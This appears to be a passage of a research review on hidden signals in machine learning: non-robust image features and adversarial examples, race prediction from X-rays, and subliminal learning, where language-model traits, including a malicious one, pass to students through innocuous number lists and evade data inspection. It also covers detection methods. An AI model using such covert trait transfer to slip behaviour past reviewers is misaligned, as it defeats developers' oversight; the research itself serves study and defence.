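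Engineers can push a network towards the strong cue with adversarial training, in which they repeatedly alter images to fool the network as it learns and train it on the altered images. In this example, doing so would lower accuracy by almost five percentage points. A designer who judges systems by ordinary test scores will therefore prefer the one that uses the imperceptible signal.

However, the cues in real photographs are not independent, and averaging helps less when their errors are correlated. The example shows that such features are possible, but an experiment is needed to show that real images contain them.

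### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues altered each photograph in a training set very slightly until a trained network misclassified it, then gave it the wrong label that the network had chosen. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat", though a person would still clearly see a dog. They trained a new network on these altered images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

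In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose each new label at random, so the visible animal was almost useless for predicting the label. In another version, they gave all images of the same class the same new label. If every dog was labeled "cat", for example, a network that learned from visible shapes would call ordinary dogs cats and score close to zero.

They used photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and from a restricted version of the larger ImageNet collection, which has nine. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the restricted ImageNet.

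| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, same replacement for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The scores of 43.7% and 64.4% are the most striking, because everything a person could see in those training images pointed to the wrong answer. The network must have learned something else that helped it classify ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and reported 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed replacements. The effect is therefore real, though its size varies.

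Critics offered less exotic explanations, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) respond to them in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Gabriel Goh showed that the small alterations could carry faint traces of ordinary, visible features. Engstrom and colleagues agree that this can happen with random labels, but say it cannot explain the result when the replacement labels are fixed, because the visible features then favour the wrong class too strongly for a small alteration to outweigh them.

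Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was copying the old one, which had been used to choose the alterations and labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the result also holds when the two networks have different designs, so the new one cannot be copying the old one's parameters. If it is copying the old one's features, they argue, this fits their own hypothesis, because the copy could do well on ordinary photographs only if those features were useful there. This reply seems right, and it means that one network passed useful information to another through pictures whose labels looked wrong to people. Researchers call a similar effect in language models subliminal learning.

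Designers can try to remove imperceptible signals from the data before training, but in one replication this gave only limited protection. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt images so that they mainly contained the features an adversarially trained network used. A network trained on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way was much harder to fool than usual. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, their network classified 42.2% of images correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3 steps out of 255, but only 2.0% at 8 steps. An adversarially trained network classified 61.6% correctly at 8 steps. Crawford and colleagues concluded that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features, which it could still extract from the rebuilt images.

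### Some adversarial examples use no real feature

Nakkiran showed that the theory does not cover every adversarial example. He changed the attack so that it pushed one network towards the wrong answer while keeping ten others on the right one. The altered images still fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but they fooled a new network only 0.8% of the time.

He then repeated the experiment with fixed replacement labels. When trained on images from the standard attack, the new network got 23.7% of ordinary photographs right. When trained on images from his modified attack, it got 2.5% right, and 75.9% of its answers were the wrong labels that its training set had attached to the visible objects. The images from the modified attack contained no useful hidden signal, so the network learned what a person would have learned from them.

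Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples from data that contained no hidden signals. His images were all black or all white, with a little noise, and one label in ten was wrong. A simple rule could classify them correctly even if an attacker moved every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. He trained a network until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test image. The weakness came from memorising the errors, since a network trained for only one pass through the data did not have it.

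Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing bugs in networks would therefore not get rid of the problem. The argument about hidden signals also requires only that some adversarial examples come from useful features.

To find out which kind is more common, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each network with different random seeds and tested the altered images on them. They counted an attack as a bug in the original network if it barely changed the copies' outputs. With a limit of 1 step out of 255, about 64% of successful attacks were bugs by their loosest threshold. The share fell to 40% at 3 steps, 15% at 5 steps and 0.2% at 8 steps. Very weak attacks therefore mostly exploit bugs in one network, while stronger ones mostly exploit features that the copies share.

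This method assumes that copies of a network learn the same features. But D'Amour and colleagues found that copies often rely on different shortcuts, and the method would count a real feature as a bug if only one copy had learned it. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail where training runs vary a lot. If it does, their figures for the share of bugs are too high.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features are features of the images at all. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they tested this with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches. They built one version of CIFAR-10 with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones, then trained networks on each by four methods, three of them self-supervised. With robust features, every method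 kept at least 79% of the accuracy it achieved when trained on the original images, but with non-robust features the worst kept only 31%. They concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one training method than real features.

This is a good reason not to think of non-robust features as deep facts about cats and dogs that people have missed. It is less reassuring about control, because a deployed system comes from one particular training method. If the system relies on a signal people cannot see, it makes little difference to them that another method would have ignored it. Li and colleagues extracted their non-robust features from networks trained with labels. They also found that adversarial examples made for networks trained by one method rarely fool networks trained by another, which would make sense if each method had its own fragile features.

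### Whether people really cannot see them

Perhaps non-robust features only look meaningless. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many of them respond to small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. To test this, they trained a network on images that looked mislabelled, so that it should learn only non-robust features, and then tested it on images built to contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network should have done no better than chance. It got between 21% and 23% right on most of the CIFAR-10 test sets, where chance is 10%, and between 24% and 31% on the nine ImageNet classes, where chance is about 11%.

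Some of this could be the leakage that Goh described. To check for this, Springer and colleagues used a network trained with fixed replacement labels. Any leftover visible features should have pushed its accuracy below chance. It scored 11% to 14% on the same CIFAR-10 tests and 22% to 24% on the ImageNet ones. So what networks use overlaps somewhat with what people see, but only slightly on CIFAR-10.

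In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 images that looked like abstract patterns but that a well-known network had confidently labelled as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Each image came with two labels, the network's and a random one from the set, and the participants had to say which one the machine had chosen. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People also did better than chance with images that looked like television static, and with handwritten digits that an attacker had altered.

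People could see the abstract patterns, and anyone could look at a golden blob and think of a bagel. Zhou and Firestone tried to deal with this by asking people to pick between the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". People still favoured the first choice for 71% of the images. However, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of the agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the small number of labels on offer. Agreement fell to near chance when its experiments controlled for the choice of images, labels and method of attack.

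Veerabadran and colleagues report that subtle adversarial changes to images influence human as well as machine perception, so the line between what people can and cannot perceive is less sharp than it first appears. But a slight influence on people's judgements would not let an inspector look at an altered image of an elephant and tell that a network will classify it as a clock. Inspectors need to be able to do that to check a system by eye.

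### What networks accept as a dog

Adversarial examples are pairs of images that look the same to people but different to a network. A network can also treat images as the same when people see them as different. *MAME* explains that vision scientists use the word "metamers" for physically different inputs that a given system treats as equivalent. For example, two lights that mix different wavelengths but look the same shade of yellow are metamers for the human eye.

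In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for artificial networks that process images or sounds. They started with a natural input, such as a photograph, and recorded how the units at one stage of the network responded to it. They then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same responses. When they matched a late stage, close to the network's final answer, people often could not recognise the result at all, even though that stage responded to it almost as it did to the original input.

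Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) described a related problem, which they named overinterpretation, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. When they hid 95% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images, networks could still classify the images confidently, although people could make out nothing meaningful in the remaining 5%. Networks trained only on such fragments still did well on the test set, so the few pixels carried real information about the images' classes. An ordinary test is therefore as likely to miss overinterpretation as to miss a shortcut.

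These experiments show why a network's correct answers are not enough to establish that its categories roughly match human ones. A network that correctly labels a thousand photographs of dogs may also apply the label "dog" to noise and scattered pixels that no person would call a dog, and testing it on more photographs of dogs will not reveal this.

### Race in medical images

All of these cases involve artificial inputs or standard test collections. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found what looks like an imperceptible signal in ordinary hospital data. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible.

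The study's three main collections of chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from Emory University) held about 680,000 images of 209,000 patients. The researchers included only Asian, Black and White patients because the other groups were too small or the hospitals had recorded them inconsistently. On new patients from the collection used in training, the networks predicted race with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, where guessing gives 0.5. On the other collections the AUC was 0.91 to 0.98, so the networks did not depend on features specific to one source, as the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues had. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans, X-rays of the neck and hand, and mammograms.

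Gichoya and colleagues then tried to work out how. They tested each plausible explanation by checking how well it predicted race without the image:

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnosed diseases | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | up to 0.65 |

None of these comes close to what the networks achieved. Bone density was another possible explanation, so the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone shows up. The AUC stayed at about 0.95, although they could not be sure that they had removed every trace of bone. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached an AUC of only 0.75, which makes it more plausible that disease is part of the explanation.

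The researchers also degraded the images to see when the signal would disappear. At 160 by 160 pixels the AUC was still above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. When the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and kept only fine detail, the networks still did well, although the radiologists on the team could not recognise the images as X-rays. In most cases a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole, so a hospital could not remove the signal by covering up a single region.

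More recent research has made the signal look less mysterious. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that technical settings contribute a great deal to it, especially the view position (how the patient stands or lies relative to the beam). *RadDiff* (2026), which presents a tool that describes in words how two sets of medical images differ, also concludes that non-biological factors largely explain the networks' success. Such a tool can find differences that correlate with race, but this does not prove that a network relies on them.

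*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) reports similar evidence from MRI scans of the heart. Networks could tell Black and White patients apart very accurately from a whole scan, but did poorly once the researchers cropped it tightly around the heart. The cue was therefore mostly outside the cropped area, perhaps in body fat or in artefacts that changed as the hospital adjusted its scanning procedure.

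Gichoya and colleagues had some evidence against a technical explanation, because models could still predict race among X-rays from one hospital and one type of equipment. But a single machine can take different views of different patients, so this evidence does not rule out view position as an explanation.

If view position explains much of the signal, that part was unanticipated but perceptible, since any radiologist can see how a patient was positioned. Other signals that now seem invisible may also prove perceptible as people learn what to look for. But a network may combine view position with hundreds of other slight differences, like the 10,000 cues in the arithmetic above, and a radiologist who knew about all of them still could not add them up by eye.

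People can sometimes detect a signal they cannot perceive if they use the right instrument. Gichoya and colleagues found the signal of race in medical images by training networks to predict patients' race from them. But they had to suspect the signal first, as with shortcuts. They suspected it because earlier studies had found that diagnostic systems performed worse for some racial groups.

A network's ability to learn race from an X-ray also does not show that a network trained to diagnose disease will use race. Gichoya and colleagues suspected that diagnostic systems do, but did not demonstrate it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reports that earlier researchers compared diagnostic networks with one trained only on everyday photographs. Racial information was about as strong in both, which suggests that the diagnostic networks had learned to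 use race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all.

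## Hidden signals passed from one model to another

AI developers often train one language model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Researchers call this distillation. Developers use it to fit the abilities of a large model into a smaller one, or to produce more training data than people could write. In the simplest version, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. In another, it learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token (a word, a number or a piece of either).

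Distillation can also pass on traits unrelated to the task. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that has no visible connection with it. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Alex Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025.

### Learning a favourite animal from numbers

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell the teacher model that it loves cats, thinks about them all the time and should let this love show in its answers. They then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550. They keep only answers that contain nothing but numbers and separators, and collect 10,000 of them. The student is a copy of the original model without the instruction about cats. The researchers train it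 on the number lists, then ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names a cat.

The training data looks like what the researchers asked for. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), a teacher model instructed to love owls was given the numbers 817, 53, 29, 751 and 372. It repeated them and added 43, 19, 582, 291 and 857.

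The effect can be large but varies widely. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. After the student model was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored owls, the share of its answers naming an owl rose on average from 1.1% to 30.7%. The share rose from 0.6% to 48.1% for whales, but only from 1.7% to 6.5% for cats. Results also differed widely between runs with the same animal.

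Results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B differ even more. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in it, and Liu and colleagues found almost none except with owls, but Hadley and Gultepe report students that named the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many examples as Nief and colleagues, which may partly explain the difference. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples.

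### Why copying numbers changes anything else

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem, which *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts in plain terms. If the teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher, whatever its subject, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

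A made-up model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Its answer to number prompts is *a* + *b*, and its tendency to name owls is *a*. Both parameters start at 1. Researchers create a teacher that names owls more often by raising *a* to 2, which also changes its answer to number prompts from 2 to 3. The student still has both parameters at 1, so its answer must rise by 1 to match the teacher's. Training raises each parameter by 0.5 because both affect the answer equally. The student now gives the same answer as the teacher, and its tendency to name owls has risen from 1 to 1.5, although no training example mentioned owls.

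This works because *a* influences both the number lists and the tendency to name owls, and does so in the same way in the teacher and the student. In a network that started from different random parameters, the ones that influence number lists may not affect how often it names owls. If the student's tendency to name owls were *a* − *b*, for example, the same training would leave it at 0.

The theorem covers a single small step, whereas real training takes many, and moving towards the teacher's parameters does not guarantee a visible change in behaviour. Liu and colleagues therefore studied how the signal builds up. For each answer *r*, they calculated a preference gap:

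*G*(*r*) = log P(*r* | trait instruction) − average of log P(*r* | neutral instruction)

If an instruction to love owls raises the probability of an answer from 1% to 1.2%, the gap is log 1.2, or about 0.18. Some of the teacher's answers have negative gaps, but the average over its answers is positive whenever the instruction changes their probabilities. This is because the average gap equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is never negative and is zero only when they are identical.

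A single answer's gap correlated only weakly with its effect on the student (0.05 to 0.27). Liu and colleagues then sorted the answers into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. A group's average gap correlated strongly with how far its student moved towards the trait (0.77 to 0.85). Some of this increase probably comes from averaging over many answers, which removes noise. But the student also averages over many answers, much as an image network can add up 10,000 cues that are each too faint to notice, whereas a person reading the lists one at a time would see nothing unusual.

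### What carries the trait

Researchers have proposed several accounts of what the student picks up. One focuses on divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. Leaving these positions out of the student's training removes most of the effect, according to work by Simon Schrodi and colleagues summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026).

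In a second account, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations (the intermediate results of its calculations). They found the teacher's vector by averaging the difference between the teacher's activations with and without the trait instruction. When they removed this vector while the teacher was generating numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. When they added it to a model with no instruction, students trained on that model's numbers acquired the trait. Resetting the corresponding part of a trained student's activations removed more than half of the trait.

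They also found that adding a trait's vector to a model usually made it better at predicting numbers from a teacher with that trait. This fits the second premise of the argument, that training rewards any useful signal. Training rewards the student only for predicting numbers, but becoming more inclined to name cats is one way to predict a cat-loving teacher's numbers.

Hadley and Gultepe disagree about the vector. In their experiments, students learned a vector when the researchers had created the teacher by adding one, but not when the researchers had given the teacher an instruction. Training a vector directly on numbers from an instructed teacher also didn't reliably pass on the trait. The two teams used different models and calculated the vectors differently. Hadley and Gultepe used prompts such as "Tell me about cats", so the teams may partly have been looking for different things.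 But these differences make it harder to explain why training a vector directly failed than why students didn't learn one from an instructed teacher.

Number frequencies alone may also be enough to pass on a bias in some models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers. They then replaced every number in a neutral model's answers with a random draw from those frequencies, so that the order of the numbers carried no information. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small research models called Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in a family called OLMo. In earlier research on larger chat models, shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers removed most of the effect. How much the effect depends on order therefore seems to vary between models.

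Hadley and Gultepe asked why a model's love of cats should affect the numbers it writes. The connection could be meaningful, for example if a cat-loving model wrote more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Or it could be an accident of the network's parameters. They tested this by adding random noise to the parameters and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful connections, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma, Google's open model, and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They ran only one version of this test and caution that it does not prove that noise drives the effect in ordinary models.

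Most of these accounts are compatible. Accidental connections could change the frequencies of some numbers, the changes could show up mainly at divergence tokens, and the student could learn something close to a vector as a result.

Nief and colleagues think the whole effect is an artefact of the training method. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes a model's parameters and trains a small set of added ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. The researchers found that the effect peaked at a middle rank and vanished when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the wording around the questions. One student trained with Qwen's usual opening instruction named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the same instruction came first, and in 12.9% without it. The original model named them in 8.9%.

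The effect is clearly fragile, but calling it an artefact is an overstatement. Tang and colleagues produced it in a Pythia model while training all the parameters, and Amjith and colleagues also found it in fully trained students.

### Whether the models need a common origin

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models, which suggested that a shared starting point was necessary. Liu and colleagues also found little transfer between different models, even when they picked the most promising 10,000 of 40,000 sequences for each student. Gemma named owls in 29.3% of answers after training on numbers generated by Gemma, but in only about 2% after training on numbers generated by Qwen or Llama.

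Tang and colleagues showed that a hidden signal can pass between models without a shared start. They used versions of Pythia that differed in random initial parameters, the order of their training data, or both. They trained thousands of students with different settings, alongside control students that learned from an unbiased model's numbers. For each pairing, they counted the students that named the target animal with a higher probability than every control, then measured how much those students had gained over their matched controls.

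| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even in the last row, far more students beat every control than chance would explain, and the largest gain was 61.1 points. But the median gain of 0.8 points is tiny, and it covers only the 19% of students that did best by this measure, so a typical student probably gained less. The strongest results between different Pythia models also often required training the students for so long that they became worse at ordinary language. In OLMo the difference was smaller, with a median of 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points when both the initial parameters and the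 training text differed. Preferences also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures.

These results suggest that accidental connections are not the whole explanation, since models with unrelated random starts should not share them. The results do not contradict the theorem, which gives a condition under which imitation moves the student towards the teacher but does not rule out other ways this could happen.

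When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its answers, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs from the same model. But this signal is less hidden, because the student receives the teacher's probability for the word "bear" at every position, even though the training text doesn't mention animals. When training used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving out animal names greatly reduced the transfer. Almost no transfer remained from one Pythia model to a larger one.

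A developer who distils from an unrelated model is therefore much less likely to pass on a trait through number lists, but cannot rule this out.

### The topic without the preference

Amjith and colleagues tested whether a trait learned from numbers also affects images. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles both text and pictures and interprets prompts for the image generator Qwen-Image. They trained students on number lists as usual, then replaced the original model in the image generator with each student in turn. With a cat student, the prompt "My favorite cute creature." produced pictures of cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Colours and art styles barely carried over to the pictures.

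They also trained students on numbers from teachers instructed to hate the animal. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-hating teacher named a cat in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of the cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. These students had mostly picked up the topic of cats rather than the teacher's attitude to them. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

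Students can also pick up a trait similar to the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared 30 traits at a time, such as 30 colours. A teacher instructed to favour emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than that of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. With 29 other traits, this would happen about 97% of the time by chance, so students do tend to learn the teacher's trait, but not precisely. A test for the teacher's exact preference could therefore miss what the student has learned.

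### Harmful traits and how to detect them

Most of these experiments use favourite animals because they are easy to count, but more serious traits can pass between models too. Liu and colleagues gave a teacher a malicious instruction and had it produce number lists. The share of malicious answers from Qwen students rose from zero to 29.5%, while in Llama it stayed below 1%. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a skill also passed from a teacher that had learned to count letters in lists of words and was right 95.2% of the time. Students trained only on its answers to unrelated instructions improved from 27.3% to 59.8%.

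In nearly all of this work, researchers deliberately gave the teacher model the trait, usually with a blunt instruction, and then trained the student only on that teacher's output. The results show that traits can pass between models this way. They provide much less evidence about whether a subtle trait that a model developed by itself would still pass on if the teacher's output were only part of a large mixture of training data.

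Checking the data is not a promising defence. Hadley and Gultepe report that neither a language model acting as judge nor a model shown many examples at once could identify the trait in Cloud and colleagues' data. They also found no trace of the animal in a model's activations while it processed the number lists. The gradients, which show how training on the lists would change the model, gave some indication of the animal when a steering vector had produced the data, but none when an instruction had.

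The trained student is easier to examine. Amjith and colleagues developed a method called the weight lens, which compares the student's parameters with those of the original model. For each of 12,688 English words, they calculate a direction τ that represents the word inside the original model. They then score each word *w* by how strongly the changes from training point in its direction:

*s*(*w*) = Σ ‖τᵀΔ*W*‖²

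Here Δ*W* is the change in one of the student's parameter matrices, and the sum covers the matrices that write to the model's main stream of activations, within a chosen range of layers. The trait's name ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For the other six, the top word was closely related to the trait, such as "kitten" for cat students. The lens ranks some word first even for a student without a trait, but its scores almost perfectly separated the students with traits from ten neutral students.

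The method worked less well on students of teachers that hated something. The hated thing was not among the top ten words for any of the 19 students, and the highest-ranked words were ones like "coward" and "stressful". A modified version that removed each top word in turn and searched again found the hated thing for about half of the students. A student's parameters can therefore contain the teacher's hostility even when its answers do not show it, which also complicates the finding about topics and preferences.

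The weight lens can only find traits that match a word or phrase on its list. Egan and colleagues tried to avoid this limitation by using one teacher to produce datasets for several different tasks, then training a separate copy of the original model on each dataset. Each task requires different skills, but the trait should affect every copy by about the same amount. They therefore look for a direction in which the copies change consistently, scoring each direction roughly by its average change divided by the variance. Suppose that in three copies the trait changes by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and a skill changes by 2, 5 and 8. The skill has the larger average change, but the trait scores 150 and the skill about 0.8.

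When Egan and colleagues removed the direction they had found, this suppressed the students' animal preferences with little effect on their task performance. Exaggerating the direction made a student mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would let an investigator discover a trait without knowing what to look for. But the method returns a direction even when there is no trait, and they tested it only on animal preferences in one model, not on backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger.

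## Correct for the system, wrong for people

According to the third premise, relying on hidden signals can produce outcomes that are correct by the training criterion but wrong for people. An output can be correct by at least three standards: it may score well on the training criterion, do what the designers intended, or fit the facts. A prediction fits the facts if it is true, and a move in a game does so if it improves the chance of winning. The three standards usually agree, which is why people judge systems by their test scores, but an output can meet one and fail another.

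### Patients with asthma

Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a well-known case from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center that the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues published in 2015. A team trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could send low-risk patients home. Neural networks were right most often. Another method produced rules that people could read, one of which implied that asthma lowered a patient's risk, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

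The pattern in the records was real. The hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they rarely developed severe complications. Caruana's *Transparent ML* (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the records cover 1,000 patients with asthma, of whom 50 died after intensive care, and 1,000 without asthma, of whom 100 died after ordinary care. A program that predicts deaths in these records should rate asthma as a sign of lower risk, because 5% is less than 10%. If the hospital had sent the patients with asthma home, perhaps 200 of them would have died. Doctors needed that figure to decide whom to send home, but the records don't contain it, so a program could predict every recorded death without providing any information about it.

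The low rating therefore met the training criterion and was true of the patients in the records, but it was the opposite of what the designers needed. Whether it is wrong also depends on who uses it. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls a model with this pattern good for health insurers, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The model forecasts what will happen to patients under the care they normally get, which is what an insurer wants.

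The team decided that the neural networks were too risky for real patients and used a simpler, less accurate model. They could have tried to remove the asthma pattern, but Caruana worried that the networks might have learned other bad patterns that the readable rules had missed. He was right to worry. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes a later model that was as accurate as the best of the original networks but easy to read. It had also learned the asthma pattern, and Caruana's 2022 slides list similar patterns for chest pain, heart disease and an obstructed airway.

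Asthma was an unanticipated signal, but people could see it because it was recorded in the patient's file. This made the problem much easier to find than if the networks had used, say, faint patterns in an X-ray.

### Plain errors and odd reasons

Many of the failures in earlier sections do not fit the phrase "correct for the system". When a network that relies on backgrounds labels a cow on a beach "camel", the label is false and nobody wanted it. The training criterion would also count it as a mistake if someone added the photograph to the data with the right label. The same is true of the altered elephant that a network labels "clock". The rules these networks learned scored well in training, but they produce errors on these images.

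Plain errors are easier to catch than patterns that are correct in the data but harmful to act on. Engineers can find the camel mistake by testing on photographs from beaches, but testing the pneumonia model on more records from the same hospital would only confirm the asthma pattern. The pattern would weaken in the records only after the hospital had acted on it and patients had died.

An output can also meet all three standards for a reason nobody would accept. Nautilus describes a network that answered questions about pictures roughly as accurately as the best humans. It looked at only a small patch of a picture at a time, so researchers could follow where it looked. When asked whether a window had drapes, it looked for a bed and stopped once it found one, probably because the windows with drapes in its training pictures were often in bedrooms. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said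 that machines pick up "facts about the dataset" rather than facts about the world.

### Move 37

An output that looks wrong to experts may be right by every standard. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, on thousands of expert games and then against versions of itself. In 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Fan Hui, a professional player quoted by Google Arts & Culture, said AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game went "against all conventional teaching". The AlphaGo team's account, reproduced by History of Information, puts the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

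AlphaGo won that game and the match, four games to one. A single win does not prove that a particular move was good, but experts came to admire this one, whose only apparent fault was that they had not expected it. Lee said the move convinced him that AlphaGo was creative.

The same account gives odds of 1 in 10,000 for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win. AlphaGo had a weakness in that position, which its developers later fixed. Humans can therefore also make very unusual moves, and AlphaGo could evaluate an unusual position incorrectly.

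Move 37 and the asthma rating would have looked similar to an expert at the time. In each case, a system with an excellent record recommended something that went against what experts had learned. Overruling the Go system would have been a mistake, and so would trusting the asthma rating. People can safely test a Go move by playing on to see who wins, and winning is what the designers wanted. The doctors had no safe test, so they had to find out where the pattern came from.

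### Accurate information that people want to exclude

Suppose pregnant applicants miss slightly more loan payments than others, and a lender's model correctly infers from shopping records that an applicant is pregnant. Refusing the loan improves the model's score. The refusal goes against the designers' intention if the lender wanted pregnancy to play no part in the decision. But if the lender cares only about repayments, the refusal meets all three standards. It may still be unfair to the applicant, and a society may have good reasons to forbid it. "Wrong for people" must therefore cover everyone the output affects, whether or not the designers share their interests.

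Removing unwanted information from the data may not help if the remaining data also carry it. For example, a hospital could delete race from its patient files, but Gichoya and colleagues found that networks can predict race from an X-ray.

| Output | Meets the training criterion? | Meets the designers' intention? | Fits the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk for a patient with asthma, used to decide who goes home | Yes | No | Yes, for patients who get intensive care |
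| The same rating, used by an insurer | Yes | Yes | Yes, for patients who get intensive care |
| Move 37 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Drapes", because there is a bed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal of a loan because of pregnancy, by a lender who wanted to ignore it | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Clock" for an altered elephant | No | No | No |

### Green, grue and lens flare

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects hidden signals with an older philosophical problem, Nelson Goodman's question of why people generalise from some properties and not others. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain time or blue after it. If that time is the start of 2030, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds will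 be blue in 2030.

Grue seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but it needs the date only when it is defined in terms of green and blue. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before 2030 and green afterwards) would have to define "green" as grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards. Goodman tried several other ways to tell properties like green from properties like grue, and concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in their practices.

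Similarly, a network trained only on photographs of cows on grass could learn to identify cows by the grass or by their shape. Both rules fit the photographs, so something else must determine which one the network applies to a cow on a beach.

W. V. Quine answered Goodman that people find green things similar because noticing them helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this evolutionary argument justifies human habits only to the extent that they have worked. It does not show that other properties would work less well, and Quine expected mature sciences to gradually drop the everyday notion of similarity. A network does not share this evolutionary history, so it may generalise from different properties, and in some fields it may do better by using them.

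Buckner's example is protein folding. In its first competition, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold did better than the leading analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that networks may do this using complex patterns spread along a protein's whole chain, much like the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs.

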